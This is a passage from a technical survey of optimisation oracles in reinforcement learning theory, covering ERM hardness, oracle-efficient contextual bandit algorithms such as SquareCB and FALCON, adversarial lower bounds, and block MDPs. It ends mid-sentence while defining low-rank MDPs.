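# Optimisation oracles in reinforcement learning theory: what the assumption provides and what it hides

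## Samples, running time and the idea of an oracle

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent takes actions in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and looks for a way of acting that earns as much reward as possible. Theorists want to know how much experience a learning algorithm needs and how long it takes to run. For environments with rich inputs, such as images, they have many good answers to the first question but few to the second. A large part of the literature therefore assumes an optimisation oracle, which is a subroutine that returns the best, or nearly the best, member of a huge set of candidate functions or policies. The analysis counts the oracle's running time as small.

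### Episodes, policies and values

In episodic reinforcement learning the agent plays many separate rounds, called episodes, of H steps each. H is the horizon. At step h the environment is in some state s_h. The agent receives an observation x_h, picks an action a_h from K possibilities and collects a reward r_h. The environment then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend on the old state and the action. Dann, Agarwal and colleagues (2018), in *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations*, give the example of a grid world in Minecraft, where the state records the position of every game element and the observation is a 3D view of the scene. The view contains enough information to work out the state, but nobody gives the agent the rule for doing so. Later papers call an environment of roughly this kind a block MDP. (MDP stands for Markov decision process, in which the next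 step depends on the past only through the present state and action.)

A policy π is a rule from observations to actions. Its value is the total reward it earns on average over an episode, V^π = E[r₁ + … + r_H], which Dann and colleagues scale to lie between 0 and 1. A value function does the same accounting from the middle of an episode: it maps an observation to the reward that a policy can expect from there to the end. For the best possible policy this function, g*, satisfies the Bellman equation,

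g*(x) = max over actions a of E[r_h + g*(x_{h+1}) | x_h = x, a_h = a],

with g* equal to zero after the last step. In words, the value of being here is the best available sum of the immediate reward and the value of wherever the agent lands next.

An algorithm is usually considered successful if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it returns a policy whose value is within ε of the best. Theorists call this a "probably approximately correct", or PAC, guarantee. The number of episodes the algorithm needs to meet it is the sample complexity.

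When the environment has S states and the agent sees them directly, the sample complexity is well understood. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives the rate as SKH³/ε² episodes up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithm can do better in general. This rate grows in proportion to S, which can be enormous when the agent observes images. Even a picture of 100 black-or-white pixels, far smaller than a real camera image, has 2^100 possible values, or about 10^30. An agent that treats each picture as a separate state will almost never see the same one twice, and what it learned from one picture won't help it with the next.

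So the agent has to generalise, and it cannot do that without some prior assumption. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves a "no free lunch" theorem that shows this for ordinary prediction. For any algorithm that learns yes-or-no labels from fewer examples than half the number of possible inputs, there is a task that some rule solves perfectly but on which the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, errs at least an eighth of the time. This is because the labels it has seen are compatible with every possible labelling of the inputs it has not seen. The solution is to fix a restricted set of candidates in advance, which can be a policy class Π, a class of value functions, or both. One example of a policy class is the set of all policies that a neural network of a given shape can represent.

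### What a finite class costs in samples and in time

The number of examples needed to pick a good policy from Π is simplest to work out in supervised learning, where the learner receives n independent examples, each listing an observation and a loss between 0 and 1 for every action. The loss of a policy π on an example is the loss of the action it would choose. L(π) is the policy's true average loss, and L̂(π) is its average loss on the n examples.

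Fix one policy before looking at the data. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent bounded quantities strays from its mean, gives

P(|L̂(π) − L(π)| > ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2nε²).

The learner needs this for every policy in the class at once, because it does not know beforehand which one it will pick. The probability that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, 2|Π|·exp(−2nε²). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n yields

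n ≥ ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2ε²).

With that many examples, every estimate is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner can then choose the policy with the lowest average loss on the data, which is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The chosen policy is at most 2ε worse than the best policy in Π, because its loss may be underestimated by up to ε and the best policy's loss overestimated by up to ε. The learner needs four times as many examples to reduce this bound to ε.

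For a class of 2^100 policies, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, ln(2^101/0.05) is about 73, and dividing by 0.02 gives about 3,650 examples. ERM would need about 14,600 examples to come within 0.1 of the best policy. But a learner that finds the minimiser by checking every policy has about 10^30 of them to evaluate, which takes 40 trillion years at a billion policies per second. Doubling the number of policies doubles this running time but adds only 35 examples to the 3,650.

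The sample bound grows with the logarithm of the class size, while the running time grows with the class size itself, and realistic classes are much bigger than 2^100. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *Lecture 3*, notes that d parameters stored as 64-bit numbers describe at most 2^(64d) functions. For a million parameters, the bound comes to about 2.2 billion examples, a large but conceivable amount of data, but the number of functions to check has more than 19 million digits.

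All of this applies to supervised learning, where one batch of examples can score every policy because each example lists the loss for every action. An agent in an environment sees the reward only for the action it took, which is already an obstacle in one-step problems (contextual bandits). Over many steps, its earlier actions also determine what it observes, so data gathered under one policy may reveal nothing about another. Still, there is a similar gap between the number of samples needed and the running time. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, report that for block MDPs the number of episodes grows polynomially with the logarithm of the class size and with the size of the hidden process. Without further assumptions on the class, the running time of the known method grows with the class size itself.

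### When the search has a shortcut

Exhaustive search is the most obvious way to carry out ERM, but sometimes a much faster method exists. Theorists mostly rely on two kinds of evidence to show that a problem has no such method.

NP-hardness is the more familiar of the two. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input size). A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Few computer scientists believe that such an algorithm exists. However, NP-hardness is a worst-case result, so it rules out a fast method that works on every input but not one that works on the inputs that arise in practice.

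A small change in the learning problem can determine whether it is computationally tractable. Consider Boolean conjunctions, which are rules on n bits such as "yes if bit 1 is on and bit 4 is off". In the realizable setting, the class contains the true rule. The learner can then start with the conjunction of all 2n possible conditions and delete each condition that some positive example violates, which takes one pass over the data. In the agnostic setting, the learner does not assume that the class contains the true rule and must find the conjunction that makes the fewest mistakes. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David report that this is NP-hard. The difference in sample size is mild by comparison. For 2^100 yes-or-no rules and the same δ, about 724 examples suffice for an error rate of 0.1 in the realizable case, compared with the 14,600 that bring ERM within 0.1 of the best rule in the agnostic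 case.

The difficulty of learning also depends on what the learner may output. A proper learner must return a member of the class, while an improper one may return any accurate predictor. The standard example is the class of 3-term DNF formulas, which are true when at least one of three conjunctions holds. Even in the realizable setting, no polynomial-time algorithm can properly learn this class unless NP-hard problems have fast randomised algorithms. Improper learning is easy because each such formula is equivalent to a single conjunction over (2n)³ new variables, one for each triple of conditions, true when at least one of the three holds. The learner computes the new variables and runs the one-pass method. Its output may not be a 3-term formula, but it predicts just as well, and Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David stress that good prediction is usually all anyone wants. A class can therefore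 be easy to learn even when ERM over it is hard.

For improper learning from random data, NP-hardness is thought to be out of reach as a tool, and theorists borrow assumptions from cryptography instead. A common one concerns noisy parities. Somebody hides a secret string of d bits. Each example consists of d random bits and one label, which is the parity (odd or even) of the bits that the secret selects, flipped with some fixed probability. Without the flips, simple linear algebra recovers the secret. Now set d = 100 and flip a quarter of the labels. There are 2^100 candidate secrets. The true one mispredicts a quarter of the labels and every other one half of them, so the 3,650 examples from before are enough to tell it apart. Finding it is another matter. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) is a recent work that rests on the standard assumption: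 no randomised polynomial-time algorithm recovers the secret with constant probability once d is large. (The assumption is about growth with d. At d = 100 there are methods far quicker than trying every secret.)

A case like this, in which few samples suffice but no polynomial-time algorithm exists under a standard hardness assumption, is called a computational-statistical gap. Nobody has proved the cryptographic assumptions, and even a proof that P ≠ NP would not establish them. People trust them because years of attacks have failed, but that trust can be misplaced. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced jointly with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer US post-quantum standards. Much recent work on the hardness of learning uses a problem related to noisy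 parity called learning with errors, which replaces bits with larger numbers and flips with small random errors. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) shows, under a strong form of the assumption that this problem is hard, that DNF formulas with polynomially many terms, instead of three, have no efficient learner, proper or improper.

### Assuming the search away

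In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary black box that solves any instance of some problem in a single step. Theorists use oracles to compare how hard problems are. If a polynomial-time algorithm can solve problem A by calling an oracle for problem B, then A reduces to B, and a fast algorithm for B would give a fast algorithm for A.

An exercise in the textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David gives an example of such a reduction. It uses one call to an ERM oracle to decide whether the vertices of a graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. Each vertex i becomes the unit vector e_i with a negative label, and each edge between i and j becomes the midpoint (e_i + e_j)/2 with a positive label. The oracle is for classifiers made of three planes, which label a point positive when it lies on the right side of all three. If the returned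 classifier makes no mistakes, each vertex is on the wrong side of at least one plane, and the first such plane can serve as its colour. Two neighbours never share a colour, because their midpoint would then be on the wrong side of the same plane, but its label is positive and the classifier makes no mistakes. Conversely, any valid colouring gives an error-free classifier.

Since three-colouring is NP-hard, a complexity theorist concludes that this ERM problem is NP-hard too. Reinforcement learning theorists instead suppose that somebody has the box and ask what else it would make possible. One of the oracles that Dann and colleagues use takes a list of observations, each with a cost for every action, and returns a policy from Π whose average cost is within a set tolerance of the minimum. This is cost-sensitive classification, the ERM problem from the 2^100 example. They concede that it is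 NP-hard in the worst case, but defend its use because it reduces further to yes-or-no classification, for which practical algorithms exist.

An algorithm is oracle-efficient if it runs in polynomial time when each oracle call is assumed to be fast. For a large policy class, "polynomial" has to mean polynomial in quantities such as H, K, 1/ε and ln|Π|, since a running time polynomial in |Π| itself would allow exhaustive search. Papers measure oracle use in slightly different ways. Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, count each call as taking time proportional to the length of the query, so the running time includes writing down the data. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) counts both the number of calls to a supervised learning oracle and the accuracy that each call requires. Under either convention, an oracle-efficient algorithm can still be impractical,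 because a polynomial number of calls may be far too many if each one requires training a large model. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) makes this criticism of earlier methods.

The task required of the oracle varies as well. Strictly speaking, an optimisation oracle must work on any dataset the algorithm gives it, while a learning oracle only has to succeed on independent examples that follow a rule in the class, which can be much easier. Rohatgi and Foster also observe that almost all earlier oracle-efficient work on block MDPs assumes proper oracles, although the final policies need not belong to any class. Properness made a large difference for 3-term formulas, so this looks like a stronger assumption than the goal requires.

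An algorithm that runs in polynomial time without an oracle is end-to-end efficient. Such algorithms exist, mostly for environments with a good deal of linear structure. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) studies environments in which the right-hand side of the Bellman equation turns linear functions into linear functions. An earlier algorithm for the deterministic case needed an oracle that maximises a linear function over all pairs of states and actions. The new algorithm only has to maximise over the actions at one given state, so when there are finitely many actions it can try them all and needs no oracle. The paper describes the wider problem as one that "appears" to have a statistical-computational gap. The hedge is apt because the known sample-efficient algorithms were intractable, which does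 not prove that every sample-efficient algorithm must be.

Golowich and colleagues give the fullest case for not insisting on end-to-end efficiency everywhere. Learning to act well in a block MDP is provably at least as hard as the corresponding prediction problem, and theorists believe that prediction is intractable in the worst case for classes as expressive as neural networks. An analysis without oracles therefore gets no further than the hardness of prediction, even though prediction tends to work in practice. Nobody has a satisfactory account of why it works, but by assuming an oracle for it, a theorist can study exploration (how the agent should gather its data) without first producing one. Cryptographers similarly work out what follows from an assumption they cannot prove.

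The drawback is that the conclusions depend on how much the oracle can do. Golowich and colleagues point out that without an oracle, block MDPs whose hidden states change deterministically look just as intractable as ones that are much harder to explore, and that both look easy with a strong enough oracle.

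## One-step decisions and how an oracle call is built

An agent that sees the reward only for the action it took has to turn its experience into a dataset that an ERM oracle can accept. The contextual bandit is the simplest setting for this, because each episode lasts one step and the agent's choices don't influence what it observes next. Langford and Zhang's *The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* was motivated by web advertising. A site shows each visitor one of several adverts and observes whether the visitor clicks on it, but not whether another advert would have done better.

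In each of T rounds, the learner observes a context x_t (the usual word for an observation here), picks an action a_t from K possibilities and receives a reward r_t(a_t) between 0 and 1. In the standard version, each round's context and rewards come independently from one fixed distribution. Researchers mostly measure performance by regret, which is the total reward of the best policy in Π minus the learner's total reward. A bound on regret also gives a bound on sample complexity, because if the regret after T rounds is at most εT, then the decision rule the learner used in a randomly chosen round is, on average, within ε of the best policy.

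The best achievable regret for a general finite class is about √(KT ln|Π|). The Exp4 family of algorithms achieves this by keeping a weight for every policy and updating them all in every round. Each round takes time proportional to |Π|, so for a class of 2^100 policies this is as infeasible as exhaustive search. The question is whether an algorithm with an oracle can achieve the same regret without enumerating the policies.

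### Two oracles and what goes into them

In symbols, the cost-sensitive classification oracle takes a list (x₁, c₁), …, (x_n, c_n), where each c_i is a vector of K costs, and returns

argmin over π in Π of Σ_i c_i(π(x_i)).

A least-squares oracle works with a class F of functions f(x, a) that predict the reward of action a in context x. It takes a list of triples (x_i, a_i, y_i) and returns

argmin over f in F of Σ_i (f(x_i, a_i) − y_i)².

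Each triple records only one action, which is all a least-squares oracle requires, so the learner can pass it the logged data unchanged. The classification oracle requires a number for every action, so the learner has to estimate the ones it didn't observe.

Importance weighting, also known as inverse propensity scoring, is the standard way to do this. The learner chooses its actions at random and records the probability p_i(a_i) with which it chose each one. It then replaces the unknown reward vector with

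r̂_i(a) = r_i(a_i) / p_i(a_i) if a = a_i, and 0 otherwise.

This vector is usually wrong on any single record but right on average. The entry for action a equals r_i(a)/p_i(a) with probability p_i(a) and 0 otherwise, so its expected value is r_i(a).

Take two contexts and two actions, L and R, and let the learner choose by tossing a fair coin. Every observed reward then doubles.

| Record (context, action, reward) | r̂(L) | r̂(R) |
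|---|---|---|
| x₁, L, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x₁, R, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, L, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₂, R, 1 | 0 | 2 |

The policy that plays L on x₁ and R on x₂ collects 2, 0, 0 and 2, so its estimated value is 4/4 = 1. "Always L" collects 2, 0, 0 and 0, for an estimate of 0.5. "Always R" also gets 0.5, and the policy that plays R on x₁ and L on x₂ gets 0. To call the oracle, the learner converts rewards to costs with c = 1 − r̂ and submits the four contexts with the cost vectors (−1, 1), (1, 1), (1, 1) and (1, −1). The oracle returns the policy with the lowest total cost, which is 0. The learner chose its four actions by coin toss, without running any of these policies, and can use the same four records to estimate the value of every policy in the class.

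Reweighting adds noise, because an entry can be as large as 1/p and its variance can be nearly that large too. For the class of 2^100 policies in the previous section, 3,650 examples were enough to estimate every policy to within 0.1 when each example listed every loss. With ten actions chosen uniformly, Bernstein's inequality (a relative of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account) guarantees the same accuracy with about 150,000 records. If the learner never tries some action in some context, reweighting cannot recover its reward. A good algorithm therefore has to choose its probabilities carefully, and the main algorithms differ in how they do so.

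### Algorithms that call a classification oracle

Langford and Zhang's epoch-greedy algorithm separates exploration from exploitation. Each epoch starts with one round in which the learner picks an action uniformly at random and adds the record to its exploration data. The learner then calls the oracle once on those data and follows the returned policy for about √(ℓ/(K ln|Π|)) rounds in epoch ℓ. It learns nothing from these rounds because they contain only the actions that the current policy prefers.

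Exploring for n rounds adds at most n to the regret and leaves the learner with a policy whose error is around √(K ln|Π|/n) in each of the T rounds. The sum n + T√(K ln|Π|/n) is smallest when n is about T^(2/3)(K ln|Π|)^(1/3), and both the regret bound and the number of oracle calls are of this order. For a million rounds, ten actions and 2^100 policies, the regret bound is roughly 88,500, ignoring constants, while the optimal rate √(KT ln|Π|) gives about 26,300.

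Epoch-greedy falls short of the optimal rate because its exploration tries plainly bad actions as often as promising ones. Randomized UCB, an algorithm from 2011, explores more selectively and achieves the optimal rate, but it needs on the order of T⁵ oracle calls over T rounds. For a million rounds, that is 10³⁰ calls, about as many as there are policies in the class.

*Taming the Monster* (Agarwal, Hsu and colleagues, 2014) reduced the total to about √(KT/ln|Π|) calls, or 380 in the same example, with the same optimal regret. Its algorithm, ILOVETOCONBANDITS, draws actions from a probability distribution Q over policies. It picks action a in context x with probability Q(a|x), after some smoothing that keeps every action possible. Q must meet two requirements. First, the policies it favours must have low estimated regret on average. Second, for every policy π in the class, the average of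 1/Q(π(x)|x) over past contexts must be at most 2K plus an allowance that grows with π's estimated regret. Because 1/Q controls the variance of the importance-weighted estimate, the second requirement makes the learner estimate the value of policies that look good accurately but allows less accuracy for those that look bad.

There is one of these variance constraints for each policy, which is too many for the learner to check one by one. A single oracle call finds the one that Q violates most. The learner adds a bonus proportional to 1/Q(a|x) to each importance-weighted reward, then calls the oracle to find the best policy on the resulting fictitious data. In the example with four records, suppose that Q picks L with probability 0.9 and R with probability 0.1 in both contexts. With the algorithm's constants and a minimum probability of 0.1, the bonus is about 11 for L and 100 for R, much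 larger than the rewards of 2. The oracle therefore returns "always R", which has only half the estimated value of the best policy, because Q rarely picks R. The learner gives this policy more weight and repeats the process until Q violates no constraint.

This use of an oracle is ingenious but demanding. The bonuses come from the algorithm's own probabilities, so the dataset is unlike those normally used in supervised learning. A method that finds good policies on natural data might well fail on it.

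### The move to regression

By 2020 the leading designers of these algorithms were largely dissatisfied with classification oracles, for reasons given in *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020). Cost-sensitive classification on arbitrary data is intractable for most policy classes, so implementations use heuristics that the guarantee doesn't cover. The algorithms also use a lot of memory, since they store the whole dataset and repeatedly make altered copies of it. Least squares, by contrast, has an exact formula for linear functions and is well suited to gradient methods for other functions.

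Regression is the easier oracle, but the algorithms that use it need a stronger assumption, realizability, which here means that F contains the true function f*(x, a) = E[r | x, a]. Importance weighting and classification work in the agnostic setting, without this assumption. Realizability is stronger because some function in F must match the average reward of every action, including the bad ones, whereas a policy only has to choose the best action.

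Realizability and a regression oracle did not immediately give optimal regret. RegCB, published in 2018, uses weighted least squares to compute a range of plausible rewards for each action, then chooses the action whose range has the highest upper end. It did well in experiments, but on some problems its regret grows in proportion to T.

Foster and Rakhlin's algorithm, SquareCB, gets the optimal rate with a different kind of oracle. An online regression oracle predicts the loss of each chosen action before seeing it. Its total squared error must exceed that of the best function in F by at most some amount Reg_Sq(T), on every possible sequence of data. In each round SquareCB asks the oracle for a predicted loss ŷ_a for every action and finds the action b with the lowest prediction. It picks every other action with probability

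p_a = 1 / (K + γ(ŷ_a − ŷ_b)),

and gives b whatever probability is left. This is inverse-gap weighting, which Abe and Long had introduced in 1999 for linear problems. The parameter γ sets how greedy the learner is. With two actions and predicted losses of 0.2 and 0.5, it tries the worse-looking one 20% of the time when γ = 10 and about 3% of the time when γ = 100.

A rough calculation shows why the formula works. If the predictions are right, an action with gap g adds g to the regret each time the learner picks it, which happens with probability at most 1/(γg). Unnecessary exploration therefore adds at most K/γ to the expected regret in each round. Now suppose some action is predicted to be worse than b by g but is really better by Δ. If the prediction for b is accurate, the prediction for the other action is off by g + Δ. The learner picks that action with probability near 1/(γg) when γg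 is large, so the oracle's expected squared error in the round is about (g + Δ)²/(γg), which is at least 4Δ/γ. Multiplied by γ, this exceeds the loss Δ from playing b. Over T rounds the regret is then at most of order TK/γ + γ·Reg_Sq(T), and the best choice of γ gives √(KT·Reg_Sq(T)).

Foster and Rakhlin's full bound is 4√(KT·Reg_Sq(T)) + 8√(KT ln(2/δ)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For a finite class F, some oracle achieves Reg_Sq(T) ≤ 2 ln|F|, which recovers the optimal rate. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) states more generally that SquareCB is optimal for F if its oracle is. The result holds even when an adversary chooses the contexts.

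The guarantee weakens if realizability fails. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (2021) proves a regret bound with an extra term of order ε√K·T when F approximates the true function to within about ε. With ten actions and ε = 0.01, this term is about 0.03 per round, up to constants, and does not shrink as the learner runs longer.

The online oracle is harder to implement efficiently. Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) point out in *Bypassing the Monster* that efficient online regression algorithms exist only for particular classes. For a general finite F, the known method takes time proportional to |F| in each round, so the enumeration now happens inside the oracle. Their algorithm, FALCON, replaces the online oracle with a least-squares oracle that works on a stored batch of data.

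FALCON divides time into epochs that double in length. At the start of each epoch it calls the oracle once on all the data so far, with no weights and no invented rewards. It then uses the fitted function with inverse-gap weighting until the epoch ends. The parameter γ increases from one epoch to the next, roughly as the square root of the amount of data, so the learner becomes greedier as its predictions improve. A million rounds take 20 epochs, or five if the learner knows T in advance and ends the first four near rounds 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000.

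A batch oracle guarantees a small error only on average over the data it received, and the learner's own choices shape those data. An action the learner avoids leaves few records, so the prediction for it can be badly wrong without much effect on the average. Simchi-Levi and Xu prove that inverse-gap weighting keeps enough probability on such actions for FALCON to work anyway. Their proof treats FALCON as holding a distribution over all possible policies, which it never has to compute, and shows that this distribution meets the same sort of variance constraints that ILOVETOCONBANDITS enforces through its oracle calls. The proof requires contexts to be drawn independently from a fixed distribution, an assumption SquareCB does not need.

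| Algorithm | Oracle | Regret | Oracle calls | Calls in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch-greedy (Langford and Zhang) | classification | T^(2/3)(K ln\|Π\|)^(1/3) | T^(2/3)(K ln\|Π\|)^(1/3) | 88,500 |
| ILOVETOCONBANDITS (Agarwal and colleagues) | classification | √(KT ln\|Π\|) | √(KT/ln\|Π\|) | 380 |
| RegCB | weighted least squares | up to order T | T^(3/2) | 10⁹ |
| SquareCB (Foster and Rakhlin) | online regression | √(KT ln\|F\|) | T | 10⁶ |
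| FALCON (Simchi-Levi and Xu) | least squares | √(KT ln\|F\|) | log T, or log log T if T is known | 20, or 5 |

The example has a million rounds, ten actions and a class of 2^100 members, and the entries ignore constants and logarithmic factors. The amount of computation per call varies. An online oracle may need only one gradient step per round, while each of FALCON's 20 calls fits a function to the whole dataset.

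All the bounds in the table grow with K, which makes them useless when the learner chooses among millions of products. Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, extend FALCON to large action sets, still with about log T calls to a batch oracle. In each round their algorithm looks for a distribution over actions that balances predicted reward against coverage, a measure of how much data from that distribution would reveal about the alternatives. They also prove that any distribution that works for their batch analysis works for the online analysis too, up to small terms, which explains why one formula serves both SquareCB and FALCON. For a general function class, however, even evaluating the coverage is a hard optimisation problem that the regression oracle doesn't solve, so the number of oracle calls leaves out a difficult part of the computation. Qin and Zhang replace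 coverage with more tractable upper bounds in particular cases, such as when rewards depend on a linear score in each context.

### How the algorithms did on real datasets

The largest empirical comparison predates SquareCB and FALCON. *A Contextual Bandit Bake-off* (Bietti, Agarwal and Langford, 2018) used 533 supervised learning datasets, treating the labels as actions and showing each algorithm only the loss of the label it picked. Each oracle "call" was a small gradient update to a linear model rather than an exact optimisation, and the software handled even cost-sensitive classification by running one regression per action.

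They compared algorithms in pairs, counting the datasets on which one did significantly better and subtracting those on which it did significantly worse. On 330 held-out datasets, with all settings except the learning rate fixed beforehand, RegCB beat every other algorithm. Surprisingly, the runner-up was a purely greedy method, which always takes the action with the lowest predicted loss and never explores on purpose. It trailed RegCB by only 7 datasets when the costs were −1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, but by 64 when the costs were 0 and 1. Under the first encoding, greedy also beat ε-greedy, which picks a random action with a small fixed probability, by 54.

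Bietti and colleagues tested an adaptation of ILOVETOCONBANDITS, removing its uniform exploration because it wasted too many rounds. Under the −1/0 encoding, the adaptation still finished 26 datasets behind RegCB. When they tuned every setting separately for each dataset, the adaptation, which had the most settings to tune, led RegCB by 37 datasets and greedy by 93.

So the ranking has little to do with the worst-case theory, in which both RegCB and greedy can fail completely. This is probably because the contexts in these datasets vary so much that a greedy learner ends up trying every action anyway. On some datasets, greedy and RegCB did explore too little, and the more cautious method won.

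The results better support the switch from classification to regression. When Bietti and colleagues held the exploration method fixed at ε-greedy and changed only how it learned from its records, importance-weighted least squares beat importance-weighted classification by a net 133 datasets. This is good evidence about approximate oracles for linear models on shuffled data, but weak evidence about neural networks or about problems in which the learner's actions affect what it sees next.

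### When an adversary supplies the data

FALCON needs so few oracle calls because its contexts come from a fixed distribution. SquareCB can handle contexts chosen by an adversary, but only because its oracle can handle them too. Hazan and Koren (2015), in *The Computational Power of Optimization in Online Learning*, proved that a batch oracle does not, in general, make efficient learning possible against an adversary.

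In Hazan and Koren's setting, a player faces N experts, which can be thought of as policies. In each round the player picks an expert, an adversary reveals its action, and the player suffers that expert's loss. The player has a value oracle, which gives the loss of one expert against one action of the adversary, and an optimisation oracle, which returns the best expert for any weighted list of the adversary's actions. Both answer in constant time. Without the optimisation oracle, reducing the average regret to a small constant takes time of order N. Hazan and Koren give an algorithm that uses this oracle to do this in time of order √N, up to logarithmic factors, and prove that no algorithm can do better. When the data are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the optimisation oracle reduces the time to about ln N.

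Square-root time is faster than checking every expert, but it is still exponential in the number of bits needed to name an expert. With 2^100 experts it means 2^50 steps, which take 13 days at a billion steps per second. With 2^200 experts it means 2^100 steps, as many as checking 2^100 experts one by one.

The lower bound uses a game in which the oracle's answer is always one round out of date. The N experts form √N blocks of √N experts each, and every block has one good expert hidden at a random position. In round t the adversary plays the number of the good expert in block t. An expert has loss 0 if it is good and its number is at least as high as the one the adversary played, and loss 1 otherwise. For example, with nine experts the blocks are 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9, and the good experts might be 2, 4 and 9. The adversary plays 2, then 4, then 9. Expert 9 has loss 0 in every round, so a player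 who knew about it would have no regret.

After the first round the player can ask the oracle for the best expert against 2. Experts 2, 4 and 9 are tied, and the oracle can answer 2, which is about to start losing. After the second round the player asks about 2 and 4, and the oracle can answer 4, which is again out of date. There is always a correct answer among the numbers in the player's query, so the oracle's answer need not give the player new information. The only other way to find a good expert in time is to test the members of a block one at a time with the value oracle. Hazan and Koren show that a player who gets the average regret below 1/2 must examine at least √N/4 experts on average. They also adapt the construction to yes-or-no classification, so the difficulty is not limited to artificial loss functions.

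There are several ways around the bound, each of which adds something the player in this game lacks. The oldest relies on structure in the losses. If the learner always plays the expert with the best record so far, an adversary can see which expert is in the lead and make it lose next. Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader adds random noise to the past losses before calling the oracle, which makes the choice hard to predict and keeps it from changing too often. It is efficient when the losses are linear in a small number of dimensions. For example, a road network has exponentially many routes, but the length of each route is the sum of the lengths of its roads, so the learner can add noise to each road's past losses and use an ordinary shortest-path algorithm as its oracle. The hidden-expert game has no such structure, and drawing separate noise for N unrelated experts would take time N.

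Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan (2018), in *Learning in Non-convex Games with an Optimization Oracle*, strengthen the oracle instead. Theirs accepts a noise vector σ along with the past losses and minimises Σ_i ℓ_i(w) − σ·w over points w in d dimensions. With it, Follow-the-Perturbed-Leader needs only polynomially many calls in d and 1/ε, for any bounded losses that don't change too abruptly, convex or not. This is consistent with Hazan and Koren's result, even though N experts fit on the corners of a cube with log₂N dimensions, because Hazan and Koren's oracle does not accept the noise term. Agarwal, Gonen and Hazan call the change moderate, and an extra linear term probably is harmless for many optimisation methods, but it matters a great deal in the game with nine experts. After two rounds, experts 4 and 9 are tied, and noise would break the tie at random, so the oracle would sometimes return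 expert 9. The player could otherwise find expert 9 only by searching, so the stronger oracle takes over the hard part of the problem.

Another approach restricts the adversary. A smoothed adversary must draw each context from a distribution that is not too concentrated relative to a fixed reference distribution, so it can't concentrate on single points. Oracle-efficient algorithms exist for this setting, but the restriction can be severe. In *Learning with Simulators*, Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues (2026) give the example of contexts drawn from an n-dimensional normal distribution with an unknown centre, where applying these methods directly gives bounds that grow exponentially in n.

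Voitovych and colleagues let the contexts come from any random process, with any dependence between rounds, and give the learner a simulator of the process. They assume that the labels come from a function fixed before the process starts. The most useful simulator is conditional, meaning that it generates a possible continuation of the contexts so far. The learner can then use simulated futures as well as the recorded past. With an agnostic ERM oracle for a class of yes-or-no rules, the learner runs in time polynomial in T and has regret of order √(dT(1 + KL)). Here d is the VC dimension, a measure of class size that also works for infinite classes, and KL measures how far the simulator is from the true process. The result covers physical systems that never settle down or forget their starting point. Earlier methods that rely on data becoming nearly independent over time do not apply to these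 systems.

A simulator that can only generate whole sequences from the beginning helps much less. In the agnostic setting, for some very simple classes, no algorithm can use it to guarantee regret that grows more slowly than T. In the realizable setting, low regret is possible, but the running time is exponential in d. Voitovych and colleagues also construct one universal simulator that covers every process a computer can sample in polynomial time. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, on which most of cryptography depends), nobody can efficiently sample continuations from this simulator, so the learner has to work with whole sequences. Its running time then grows as T to a power proportional to d.

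## Exploration over many steps

When an episode lasts many steps instead of one, the learner's policy determines which data it sees, and the learner cannot gather data about some parts of the environment until it has learned how to reach them.

Importance weighting alone does not solve this. If the learner picks all H actions uniformly at random, an episode agrees with any given policy with probability only 1/K^H. No other method avoids this exponential dependence on H in general. Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*, give a lower bound of order K^H episodes that holds even when the logarithm of the class size is small. An example is a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to its own ending and only one ending gives a reward. With ten actions and 20 steps there are 10^20 endings, so a class with one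 value function for each possible location of the reward has 10^20 members. In supervised learning, about 2,500 examples would be enough to estimate the loss of every member to within 0.1. In the tree, each episode checks only one ending, so the learner needs about 5 × 10^19 episodes on average to find the reward.

### Block and low-rank MDPs

The tree is hard to explore because no two branches have anything in common. Theorists therefore study environments in which a few hidden factors govern a huge number of observations.

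A block MDP has a finite set of hidden states, and the distribution of the next hidden state depends only on the current one and the action. Each state s produces observations from its own distribution q(·|s), and no observation can come from two different states. A decoder therefore exists that maps every observation to the state that produced it, but the learner doesn't know this decoder.

Suppose a robot's camera faces a door that is either open or shut. Changes in light and camera noise make countless pictures possible, but each shows either an open door or a shut one. Pushing a shut door opens it 90% of the time. Let q(x'|open) and q(x'|shut) be the probabilities of picture x' when the door is open and when it is shut. After the robot pushes a shut door, the probability that the next picture is x' is 0.9·q(x'|open) if x' shows an open door and 0.1·q(x'|shut) if it shows a shut one. This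 is the inner product of two short vectors. The first, (0.9, 0.1), depends on the current picture and the action. The second, (q(x'|open), q(x'|shut)), depends on the next picture and always has one zero entry.

A low-rank MDP keeps this form without the hidden states. Its transition probabilities are

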